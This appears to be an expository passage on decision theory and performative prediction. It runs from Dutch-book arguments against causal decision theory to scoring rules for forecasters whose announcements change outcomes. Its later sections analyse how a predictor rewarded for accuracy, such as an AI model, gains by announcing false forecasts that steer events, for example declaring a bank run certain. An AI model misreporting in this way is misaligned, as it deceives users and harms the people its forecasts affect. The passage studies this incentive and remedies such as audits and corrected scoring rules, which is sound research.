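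Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a Dutch book.

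### Replies to the bet

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance, so a causalist who denies that anyone could predict him well enough has to rule out even modest accuracy. Suppose she guesses which box he will buy with 55% accuracy and puts $2.10 in the other. At least one box looks worth $1.05 or more to him, so he buys one for $1, and she makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.05, on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

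The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller couldn't foresee how it would land, the buyer would make $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks tossing a coin above the better of the two boxes, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically instead is still following CDT. The seller can also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize.

Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the buyer ends up equally likely to buy each box. Each then has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying still looks at least $0.50 better than declining. If a predictable habit then determines which box he takes, he loses money as before. Some causalists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one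 box, the other looks better. If he is sure he will decline, both boxes are probably full, so buying looks better.

Another reply is that CDT's advice may reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT advises committing to one box before the predictor acts but taking both afterward, because the agent can then no longer influence whether the million is there. In the seller case, though, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that the buyer forecasts his purchase on Monday and makes the choice on Tuesday.

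He could instead follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing is clearly better than paying to cancel, so he would avoid the certain loss. But if there is no earlier decision, he still buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. The rule also gives odd results. Suppose an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On one reading of the rule, the mere fact that she had that trivial decision to make before the scan means she should take one box.

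The most promising repair has the buyer use several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He then declines both boxes, and he would still take both in Newcomb's problem. But this changes how CDT handles uncertainty in general, and he can turn down two bets even though he knows that at least one would win. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that causalists must either modify CDT substantially or give it up. Their argument does show that a buyer who follows standard CDT loses money to a competent seller. A causalist can accept the loss as a consequence of being predictable, but has to admit that a buyer could avoid it by declining both boxes.

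### Laws of nature as predictors

A theory of physics can also serve as the predictor. If determinism is true, the state of the world yesterday and the laws of nature together fix what everyone does today. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet devised by Ahmed, in which an agent who is certain of determinism wins or loses money by raising her arm or keeping it down.

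| | The past and the laws make her keep it down | The past and the laws make her raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine whether an agent raises her arm. If they determine that she raises it, raising it loses her $1 and keeping it down would lose her $10. If they determine that she keeps it down, keeping it down wins her $1 and raising it would win her $10. She can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in both cases, so causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to raise it. But she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and certain to win $1 if she keeps it down. CDT's calculation uses the $10 prize and the $10 loss even though both are impossible. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that cannot make a mistake.

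Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016. According to Fusco, Joyce thinks that if such laws hold, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so she doesn't really face a decision. He concludes that she should ignore the possibility that they hold and choose as if the laws didn't settle what she does. But if she is certain of determinism, she then has nothing to base a choice on. If she is only nearly certain, on his view she should raise her arm and lose $1, when keeping it down would almost certainly have won $1.

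Adam Elga (2022) argued that CDT cannot both recommend two-boxing and give the intuitively right answer to a simple bet on the laws of nature. In both of his problems, an agent is confident in a deterministic theory. In the first, raising her hand is a bet that the theory is true, and keeping it down is a bet at the same stakes that it is false. It seems she should raise it. In the second, she gets a large prize if the past was of a kind that, according to the theory, leads her to raise her hand. She also gets a small prize for keeping it down, which is what a two-boxer does.

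Elga's proof compares what is probable on the supposition that she raises her hand with what is probable on the supposition that she doesn't:

- If she raises it and the theory is true, the past was of the hand-raising kind. So, supposing that she raises it, the theory is at most as probable as that kind of past.
- A two-boxer, however small the extra prize, can't treat that kind of past as more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't.
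- If she keeps it down and the past was of that kind, the theory is false.

So the theory is no more likely to be true if she raises her hand than it is to be false if she keeps it down. Betting on the theory therefore can't look better than betting against it.

Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same probabilities in both problems, because the prizes affect what she expects to do. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She starts out 75% sure that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, and Skyrms's procedure makes her increasingly sure of staying. In a second problem, she has $20 in her bank account if a predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he expected. Going is now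 always $5 better, so she becomes increasingly sure of going. She starts both problems with the same beliefs, but by the time she acts they have changed in opposite directions.

This blocks Elga's proof, which requires the same probabilities in both problems. Unlike Skyrms, Fusco also allows the woman to go to Secaucus for the $15, since going looks better than staying once she is more than 40% sure she will go. But the defence doesn't work for Ahmed's bet, where raising the arm is $9 better whatever the agent expects to do.

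Kment's own theory combines CDT and EDT. The agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, including the laws and the past, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If she is certain that they fix her choice, this gives the same answer as EDT. If she is certain that they don't, it gives the same answer as CDT. Otherwise the value of an act is

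w × (its EDT value if the facts fix her choice)
+ (1 − w) × (its CDT value if they don't)

where w is her probability that the facts fix her choice, assuming that they are compatible with the act. In Ahmed's bet, w is 1 and she keeps her arm down.

In Newcomb's problem, the theory favours one-boxing even when w is small. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and w is the same for both acts. One-boxing has an advantage of $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing has an advantage of $1,000 under CDT, so one-boxing is better if w exceeds about 0.1%. Under these assumptions, only someone almost certain that the past doesn't fix her choice should take both boxes.

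### Knowing the future

In all these cases, the prediction comes from earlier evidence. If someone could really see the future, the events themselves would cause the prediction. Lewis thought such foreknowledge was a bigger problem for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that it raises no new problem for CDT.

Suppose a reliable seer says that a fair coin will land tails, and someone offers an agent a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. A version of CDT that uses only the coin's 50% chance values the bet at $25, whatever the seer said. Gallow agrees that this is terrible advice, but blames how this version works out what would happen if the agent bet. Betting doesn't affect how the coin lands, so she should hold the result fixed when working this out. CDT then values the bet at −$50.

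In another of Gallow's cases, the agent does affect the event. She must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, her payoff is the same however it lands. The seer says that whichever coin she flips will land tails.

It may seem obvious that she should flip the white coin. But if she does, the prophecy was about the white coin, and the black coin would still have had a two-in-three chance of winning. Flipping it would have been worth $30 on average. If c is her probability of flipping the black coin, then

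U(black) = 30 × (1 − c) − 90 × c
= 30 − 120c

CDT recommends the black coin if c is below 25% and the white coin if c is above it. This is the same instability as in Damascus. Gallow thinks the instability is a real problem for CDT, because an option shouldn't stop being permissible just because the agent is going to take it. But ordinary predictors also raise this problem, so foreknowledge adds nothing to it.

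A prediction can also reinforce a choice. In Gallow's happier version of the Damascus case, a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she expected the traveller to visit. The surer the traveller becomes of going to either city, the better that city looks, so CDT recommends whichever one the traveller already expects to choose.

Public predictions can also be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. A forecast of heavy traffic can make itself less accurate, much as the traveller's choice of a city is evidence against going there when Death is waiting. A forecast of a bank run can make itself more accurate, much as her choice is evidence in its own favour when there is cake. Forecasters therefore have to consider which number they will announce when working out which number is accurate. But the traveller's choice is only evidence about what Death wrote, whereas a forecast causes its readers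 to react. Forecasters may also have a way out that she lacks when Death is waiting. Neither city is safe once she is sure she will go there, but if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, there is always a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it.

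## Can a prediction remain true after it is announced?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy using economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He saw this as a problem for all predictions about society, but not for predictions about nature.

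Merton's parable of the bank run seemed to support him. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, Oedipus tries to escape a prophecy that he will kill his father, but gets into a fight and kills a stranger who turns out to be his father.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied that a public prediction can still be correct. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. Grunberg and Modigliani started with a forecaster who can already make correct predictions if she keeps them private, so that nobody reacts to them. To do this, she must know how people form expectations and act on them, so she can work out how they would react to any announcement. She then only has to find a prediction that will be correct once people have reacted to it.

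Suppose a candidate would win 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point by which a forecast puts her above 50% costs her 0.6 points, because some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need their votes. In percentages,

f(p) = 58 − 0.6 (p − 50)

If the forecaster announces 58%, the candidate gets only 53.2%. If the forecaster announces 55%, the candidate gets 55%.

### Why a correct forecast exists

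The same thing works for any continuous reaction function, as long as forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Then

g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0
g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0

If g is zero at either end, the forecast at that end is correct. Otherwise g starts above zero and ends below it. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals zero somewhere in between, and at that point f(p) = p.

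Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The proof doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. In the election example, the forecaster could start from 58% and keep replacing her figure with the result it would produce. This gives 53.2%, 56.1%, 54.4% and so on, approaching the correct forecast of 55%. But if each additional point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 2 points instead of 0.6, the correct forecast would be about 52.7%. Starting from 58%, the same method would then give 42%, 74% and 10%, moving further from the correct forecast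 each time.

### When no forecast is correct

There can be no fixed point if people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast. Suppose a city announces the probability that a motorway will jam on Friday evening. If it announces 50% or more, so many drivers stay away that the probability falls to 10%. If it announces less than 50%, they drive as usual and the probability is 80%. Any forecast below 50% is therefore too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

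The line always starts on or above the square's diagonal and ends on or below it. The line can miss the diagonal only by jumping down across it, as it does here at 50%. If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, the line never jumps down, so there is always a correct forecast, however suddenly people react.

Real drivers differ in how much risk of a jam they will accept, so the probability of a jam may fall steeply as the forecast rises, without jumping. Suppose it falls steadily from 80% to 10% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. A forecast of about 49.86% is then correct. But if the city rounds its forecasts to whole numbers, none of them is correct, because announcing 49% leads to an 80% chance of a jam and announcing 50% leads to a 45% chance.

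Critics of Simon's proof raised similar objections. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argued that Simon had misapplied Brouwer's theorem. As Harel (2026) explains in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, one of their reasons was that voters usually see poll results as round numbers, so their reactions can't be continuous. Another objection is that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can win 40% or 50% of the vote, but not 45%. As late as 1998, the physicist John Barrow wrote in a letter published under the heading *In short* that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete choices.

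Forecasters can often avoid the second objection by announcing a probability or an average instead of an exact result. Even with ten voters, a candidate's chance of winning can be any number between 0 and 1. Rounding remains a problem, but how serious it is depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. In the first election example, rounding to the nearest point would make the forecast wrong by less than a point.

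Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more realistic model, with trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative in principle.

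Harel adds that forecasters may be unable to work out the reaction function, because people can react creatively. In his example, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer then invents a technology that can. Harel admits that creative acts are hard to foresee even when nobody has announced a prediction. The physicist could also have assigned some probability to such an invention, so the example is stronger against confident forecasts than against probabilistic ones.

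### When several forecasts are correct

If people's reactions reinforce a forecast, several different forecasts may each come true if announced, as with the bank run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an AI model that predicts a stock's price a year ahead, while its users trade on its answers. A forecast that the price will fall can cause a sell-off that makes it fall, and a forecast that it will rise can attract buyers who push it up.

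Let p be the announced probability that the stock will rise over the year, and suppose that

f(p) = 0.2 if p is at most 0.4
f(p) = 0.2 + 3 (p − 0.4) if p is between 0.4 and 0.6
f(p) = 0.8 if p is at least 0.6

The model can then correctly announce 20%, 50% or 80%. The company is the same in each case, and only the traders' behaviour differs.

Two different forecasts can both be correct only if people react strongly enough that the outcomes are as far apart as the forecasts. If changing the forecast always changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. In the standard example, changing a forecast near 50% changes the outcome three times as much. This also makes the 50% forecast unstable. Announcing 51% makes the probability 53%, announcing 53% makes it 59%, and announcing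 59% makes it 77%.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a similar example in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the oracle announced it. Whichever number the oracle gives, it affects the company's future in a way the founder didn't ask for.

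### Machines that defy predictions

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, it seems such an intelligence could predict everything. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks what would happen if this intelligence had to tell its predictions to a machine that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do.

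It is easy to build a deterministic machine that makes every prediction entered into it wrong. For example, a box with a red light and a green light could flash red when someone enters the prediction "green", and green when someone enters "red".

Grunberg and Modigliani's argument doesn't apply to the box, because the box accepts only two predictions. If it accepted probabilities, and flashed green with probability 1 − p when the announced probability of green was p, then announcing 50% would be correct. To make every announced probability wrong, the box would need a sudden threshold like the one in the traffic example.

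Ismael gives two reasons why determinism doesn't guarantee a successful predictor. One is that in a deterministic universe, only the complete state of the world fixes the future. A predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without being able to tell that it had them all, and something it had missed might affect the box. Special relativity makes this worse, because some influences that will reach the box before it flashes start so far away that no signal from them could have reached the predictor yet.

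The other reason is that the predictor's announcement helps cause the flash. To calculate the colour, the predictor first has to know what it will announce, but whichever colour it announces, the other one flashes. This problem disappears if it keeps its prediction hidden from the box. An onlooker who hears the announcement can also easily predict which light will flash. So a failed public prediction isn't evidence that the event was undetermined. The problem also isn't limited to human affairs, as Merton thought it was, since a box with two lights can defeat a prediction.

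### True predictions can still be at fault

A forecast can also be accurate for a bad reason. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling prophecies typically occur when people mistakenly treat something as fixed even though their own use of the prediction changes it.

King and Mertens's main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who would soon make remarkable intellectual progress. In fact, the researchers had chosen about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens cite a warning in a later review against overstating the size of such effects. But if the teachers had checked only whether the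 prediction came true, they would have had no reason to doubt the test.

A self-fulfilling prediction can hide bad data or poor reasoning, because there is no failed prediction to prompt people to look for a mistake. For example, police may send extra patrols to an area because software predicts a lot of crime there. The patrols then record more crime than they otherwise would have, even if people in the area behave as before. The records seem to confirm the prediction, so nobody has an obvious reason to correct the software. Similarly, Kopec argues that in science, a prediction's success is doubtful evidence for the theory behind it if the prediction helped to make itself true.

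Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies also helped to explain racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers whom the unions had shut out took jobs with employers facing strikes. This seemed to prove the unionists right. But in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

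### The influential forecaster's dilemma

A prediction can also be useful because it turns out to be false. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed. Its inhabitants repented, and the city survived. Similarly, a teacher may warn a student that he will fail a test, which prompts him to study and pass. The warning helped him, but it now looks mistaken, so other students may ignore the teacher's next one.

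Levmore thinks well-known investors such as Warren Buffett face the same problem. If Buffett's firm buys a company's stock at $30, its purchases and those of his imitators may raise the price to $33. His choice then looks right, at least until the company's earnings show whether the stock is worth that much. But if he avoids private equity funds, which mostly invest in companies whose shares aren't publicly traded, he may look wrong because other investors follow him and withdraw their money. With less money, the funds invest only in their best opportunities, so their average return rises.

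Suppose the funds can finance four projects of equal size, which return 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%. The average return is 10%. If Buffett forecasts 10% and half the money leaves, the funds finance only the best two projects and earn 14%. If he forecasts 12% and only a quarter of the money leaves, they finance the best three and earn 12%, so his forecast is correct.

Levmore expects that repeated experience would bring Buffett and the market to such an equilibrium. When disasters are rare, forecasters and their audiences don't have the same chance to learn. A teacher can protect her reputation by saying that the student will pass if he studies three hours a day, but if he does, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Levmore suggests that the best test of a forecaster's skill would be a series of predictions that nobody else hears. Without such a test, even an excellent forecaster may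 have reason to announce something other than her best prediction, or to keep quiet about a disaster that a warning could prevent.

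## Does a predictor rewarded for accuracy gain by influencing the outcome?

If people react to its forecasts, a predictor rewarded only for accuracy can raise its score by changing what happens as well as by being right. It has this incentive even if it lacks the motives that lead some forecasters to announce something other than their best prediction, such as concern for their reputations or for what people will do.

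Suppose a predictor follows CDT, its only act is to announce a probability p, and its utility is its score. People's reactions are effects of the announcement, so the predictor calculates its expected score using f(p), the probability of the event if it announces p. A predictor following EDT would choose the same announcement, because the announcement is connected to the outcome only through its effects.

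Say a website uses such a predictor to forecast whether a town's petrol stations will run dry by Sunday. The higher the forecast, the more drivers rush to fill up, so that

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only correct public forecast is 40%. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor's expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²
= f(p)(1 − 2p) + p²
= 0.2 + 0.1p

This is lowest at p = 0, so the predictor does best by announcing no chance of a shortage, even though it knows the chance will then be 20%.

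The expected loss again splits into the squared error, (p − f(p))², and a term for how unpredictable the outcome is, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Announced | Actual chance | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

By announcing 0% instead of 40%, the predictor adds 0.04 to its loss through error but saves 0.08 by making the outcome more predictable.

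In this case the false forecast helps the town, since it makes a shortage less likely. But if f(p) were 0.3 + 0.5p, the correct forecast would be 60% and the expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. The predictor would then announce that a shortage was certain, which would raise the probability of a shortage to 80%. The predictor's score improves when the outcome is more predictable, whether or not the outcome is good for the town.

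The logarithmic rule penalises a predictor without limit for giving 0% to something that then happens, so it rules out the most extreme false reports. But a less extreme false report can still score best. In the original example, the best report is about 18%, and the chance of a shortage is then about 29%.

### How far the best report is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues asked how inaccurate such a predictor's reports would be. They assumed that the predictor knows f and chooses its report to maximise its expected score. They counted a report as honest if it is a fixed point of f.

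Their answer is easiest to understand by looking at the predictor's stake in the event. Let g(p) be how much better it scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, once it has reported p. Under the quadratic rule,

g(p) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

A predictor that has announced 10% scores 0.8 worse if the event happens than if it doesn't, so it has an incentive to prevent the event. A predictor that has announced 90% has an equally strong incentive to make it happen. At 50%, the score is the same either way, so the predictor has no incentive to influence the outcome.

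Raising the report slightly changes how accurate it is, and also changes the probability of an event in which the predictor has a stake. At the best report these two effects cancel out, unless the best report is 0% or 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues express this as a condition that, for a yes-or-no event, comes to

g′(p) × (p − f(p)) = f′(p) × g(p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the outcome moves for each small change in the forecast. The rate at which the stake changes, g′(p), also determines how heavily the rule penalises small errors. Under the quadratic rule it is always 2, so the condition becomes

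p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

The error in the best report is therefore the slope multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. For example, suppose drivers react half as strongly, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p. The correct forecast is still 40%, but the best report is 35%, which leads to a 38.75% chance of a shortage. The predictor gains only about 0.001 by misreporting. In the original example, where the slope is 0.5, the two sides of the condition are never equal. Lowering the report always helps the predictor, so the best report is 0%.

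A fixed point between 0% and 100% can satisfy the condition only by coincidence, when the slope is zero there or the predictor has no stake. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for a smooth reaction function chosen at random, under fairly mild assumptions about how it is chosen, the probability that such a fixed point is the best report is zero.

They also proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. The proof starts with people who make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. All reports are then honest, but some earn a higher expected score than others. They then change f slightly so that only one report, a lower-scoring one, is still correct. A higher-scoring report is now slightly false, but if the change is small enough, it still scores better than the correct one.

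The condition also limits how large the error can be. If the slope is never steeper than L in either direction, the best report is at most L/2 from the truth under the quadratic rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. If L is 0.5, these limits are 25 and 11 percentage points. A predictor with little influence therefore can't gain by telling large lies. The same is true of traders who each supply a small share of the money in a prediction market, since none of them can move the overall forecast much. Schitter and Abriola's *Mercados de predicción y predicciones performativas* extends this result to markets with several rounds of predictions.

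However, a predictor can influence the outcome greatly and still report accurately. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of a shortage 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and the chance stays at 80% for higher ones. The only correct forecast is 80%, which has an expected loss of 0.16. If the predictor announces 0% instead, the chance of a shortage falls to 2.4% and the expected loss falls to 0.024. Its record would show an error of only 2.4 percentage points, even though announcing 0% rather than 80% had cut the chance of a shortage from 80% to 2.4%.

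### Choosing between several correct forecasts

When several forecasts would be correct, a predictor rewarded for accuracy still favours some over others. A correct forecast has zero squared error, which leaves only the unpredictability term, p(1 − p). This term is highest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end. Under any rule that treats the two outcomes alike, the predictor prefers the correct forecast furthest from 50%.

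In the bank-run example, the expected loss is 0.24 at the 60% fixed point but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The quadratic rule therefore gives the predictor no reason to prefer the forecast that probably keeps the bank safe over the one that probably ruins it.

If the predictor can also give false forecasts, the tie disappears:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
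| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The predictor's best report is that a bank run is certain. Depositors react to this report so strongly that a run becomes nearly certain, and the predictor scores better than it could with any honest forecast.

Some proper rules treat the two outcomes differently. Suppose the newspaper adds 0.1 to the predictor's loss whenever a run happens, whatever the forecast was. The rule is still strictly proper, because the penalty wouldn't change which report was best if forecasts had no effect. Since forecasts do have an effect, the penalty gives the predictor an extra reason to prevent a run. The expected loss is about 0.086 for announcing 3% and about 0.149 for announcing 100%. A fixed bonus for runs would also leave the rule strictly proper, but would give the predictor an extra reason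 to encourage one.

The newspaper could use such a penalty to steer the predictor towards the safer forecast. But it would then be rewarding the predictor for influencing depositors, and would have to know in advance which outcomes to encourage. A penalty on runs also doesn't protect depositors from false reassurance.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points is never the best one available. For a yes-or-no event, the best fixed point is therefore always the highest or the lowest, so 60% could never be the best in the bank-run example.

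### Can a better scoring rule make the predictor honest?

For yes-or-no events, the right scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided that f is never steeper than some known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with rules in which the stake grows exponentially with the report:

g(p) = e^(Kp)

The stake divided by its rate of change is then always 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.5, K has to be 50. In the petrol example, the predictor would then announce 42%, and the chance of a shortage would be 41%.

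However, the penalties become very uneven. With K = 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and about 72 billion times as large at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI model trained this way might also learn to predict much better in one range than in the other.

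They proved that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this defect. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially. Because g(p) is always positive under the exponential rule, the predictor always has an incentive to make the event happen. In the bank-run example, it would choose a forecast near 90%, which would be close to the truth but would make a run very likely.

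With three or more outcomes, even an uneven rule can't make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast for three outcomes can be drawn as a point inside a triangle, with a corner for each outcome. Honest forecasts with the same expected score lie along curves in the triangle. People may react to a shift in the report along one of these curves in a way that makes the outcome easier to predict. The predictor then gains by shifting its report, and any rule leaves it some room to do so.

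This proof establishes only a small minimum error. When influence is weak, that minimum is about 0.013 times the maximum slope, with error measured as the straight-line distance between probability distributions. The proof therefore rules out perfect scoring rules for three outcomes, but it does not show whether some rule could keep errors small enough for practical purposes.

### How large the errors were in simulations

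Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best forecasts in simple simulated worlds where the outcome depends linearly on the forecast. For yes-or-no events, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and tried different fixed points. The largest errors reached the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. Above 0.5, they shrank, because when the slope is close to 1, almost any forecast nearly makes itself true.

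They then generated 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and stopped 52 of the calculations because they took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the truth was 0.100, which is equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138, or about 10 points. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point, or about 11 points.

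Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger, with a correlation of about 0.31. They also tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.41.

The simulations show that large errors can occur even when nobody has designed the reaction function to cause them. These figures aren't estimates of how wrong a real predictor would be, because the random functions gave forecasts a lot of influence, and most real forecasts have little effect on what they predict.

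### Auditing the predictor

Another approach is to fine a predictor for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who receives a score but also faces an audit. The expected fine is zero for an honest report and grows smoothly as the report moves away from the honest one.

In Chan's "drift" model, the probability moves part of the way from its original value q towards the forecast:

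f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q

The petrol example fits this model, with q = 0.4 and α = 0.5. If the expected fine is c(p − q)² and c is large enough, the best report under the quadratic rule is

q + α(2q − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α)

or 0% or 100% if this falls outside that range. For the petrol forecast it works out as 0.4 − 0.05/c. The predictor announces 35% if c is 1 and 39.5% if c is 10, but it never quite announces 40%.

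Chan proved that under a strictly proper rule, no finite fine makes the predictor fully honest unless q is 0%, 50% or 100%, because the fine shrinks faster than the lie does. Reducing the forecast by one point brings a fine of only 0.0001c, but it lowers the rest of the predictor's expected loss by 0.001. However large c is, a small enough lie lowers the predictor's total expected loss.

This depends on Chan's assumption that the fine grows smoothly from zero. In the petrol example, a fine proportional to the size of the lie would make exactly 40% the predictor's best report, provided the fine was more than 0.1 times the distance between the report and 40%.

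Chan's solution is to pay the expert a fixed amount regardless of the outcome and keep the audit. The expert then has no stake in what happens and avoids the fine by being honest. For a human forecaster, this would be like a salary with a penalty for lying. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. To measure how far a report is from the truth, an auditor would also already have to know a good deal about the truth.

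Another difficulty is deciding what the auditor should count as honest. Chan uses the original probability q. In the drift model this is also the correct public forecast, but in Chan's other model, "reversion", it usually isn't. In that model, extreme forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, as when the favourite's supporters don't bother to vote. If a candidate's original chance is 90%, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. Chan's audit would reward the forecaster for publishing 90% even though she knew it would be wrong once people had read it.

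### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the problem to the unpredictability term. They prove that, under ordinary scoring rules, if a correct forecast earns a higher expected score for some distributions than for others, people can react in ways that make a false forecast the best one. This holds even if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each way people might respond.

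Their remedy is to score only the error. If the event had a known probability, this would be easy, but whoever pays the forecaster usually sees only whether it happened. Boeken and colleagues therefore estimate the unpredictability from repeated outcomes and subtract it. If the same forecast p applies to n similar cases, and the event happens in a share m of them, the corrected quadratic loss is

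(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

Two cases are enough to calculate the corrected loss. Suppose the website publishes the same petrol forecast for two similar towns, which react in the same way but independently of each other. If it forecasts a 0% chance of a shortage, each town has a 20% chance of one. The corrected loss is then 1 if both towns have a shortage and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This equals the squared error between the forecast and the actual chance, (0 − 0.2)².

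If the website announces 40%, each town has a 40% chance of a shortage:

| Towns with a shortage | Probability | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 0.16 |
| One | 48% | −0.24 |
| Both | 16% | 0.36 |

The average is zero, so the honest forecast now scores better than the false one. The estimate from two towns is very noisy, but the noise averages out, so it doesn't affect a predictor that maximises its expected score.

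The method needs events that repeat under the same forecast. It could work for petrol shortages in many similar towns, but a particular bank may collapse only once. Chance differences between towns would average out, but if a shortage in one town helped cause a shortage in another, the formula would no longer measure the error correctly.

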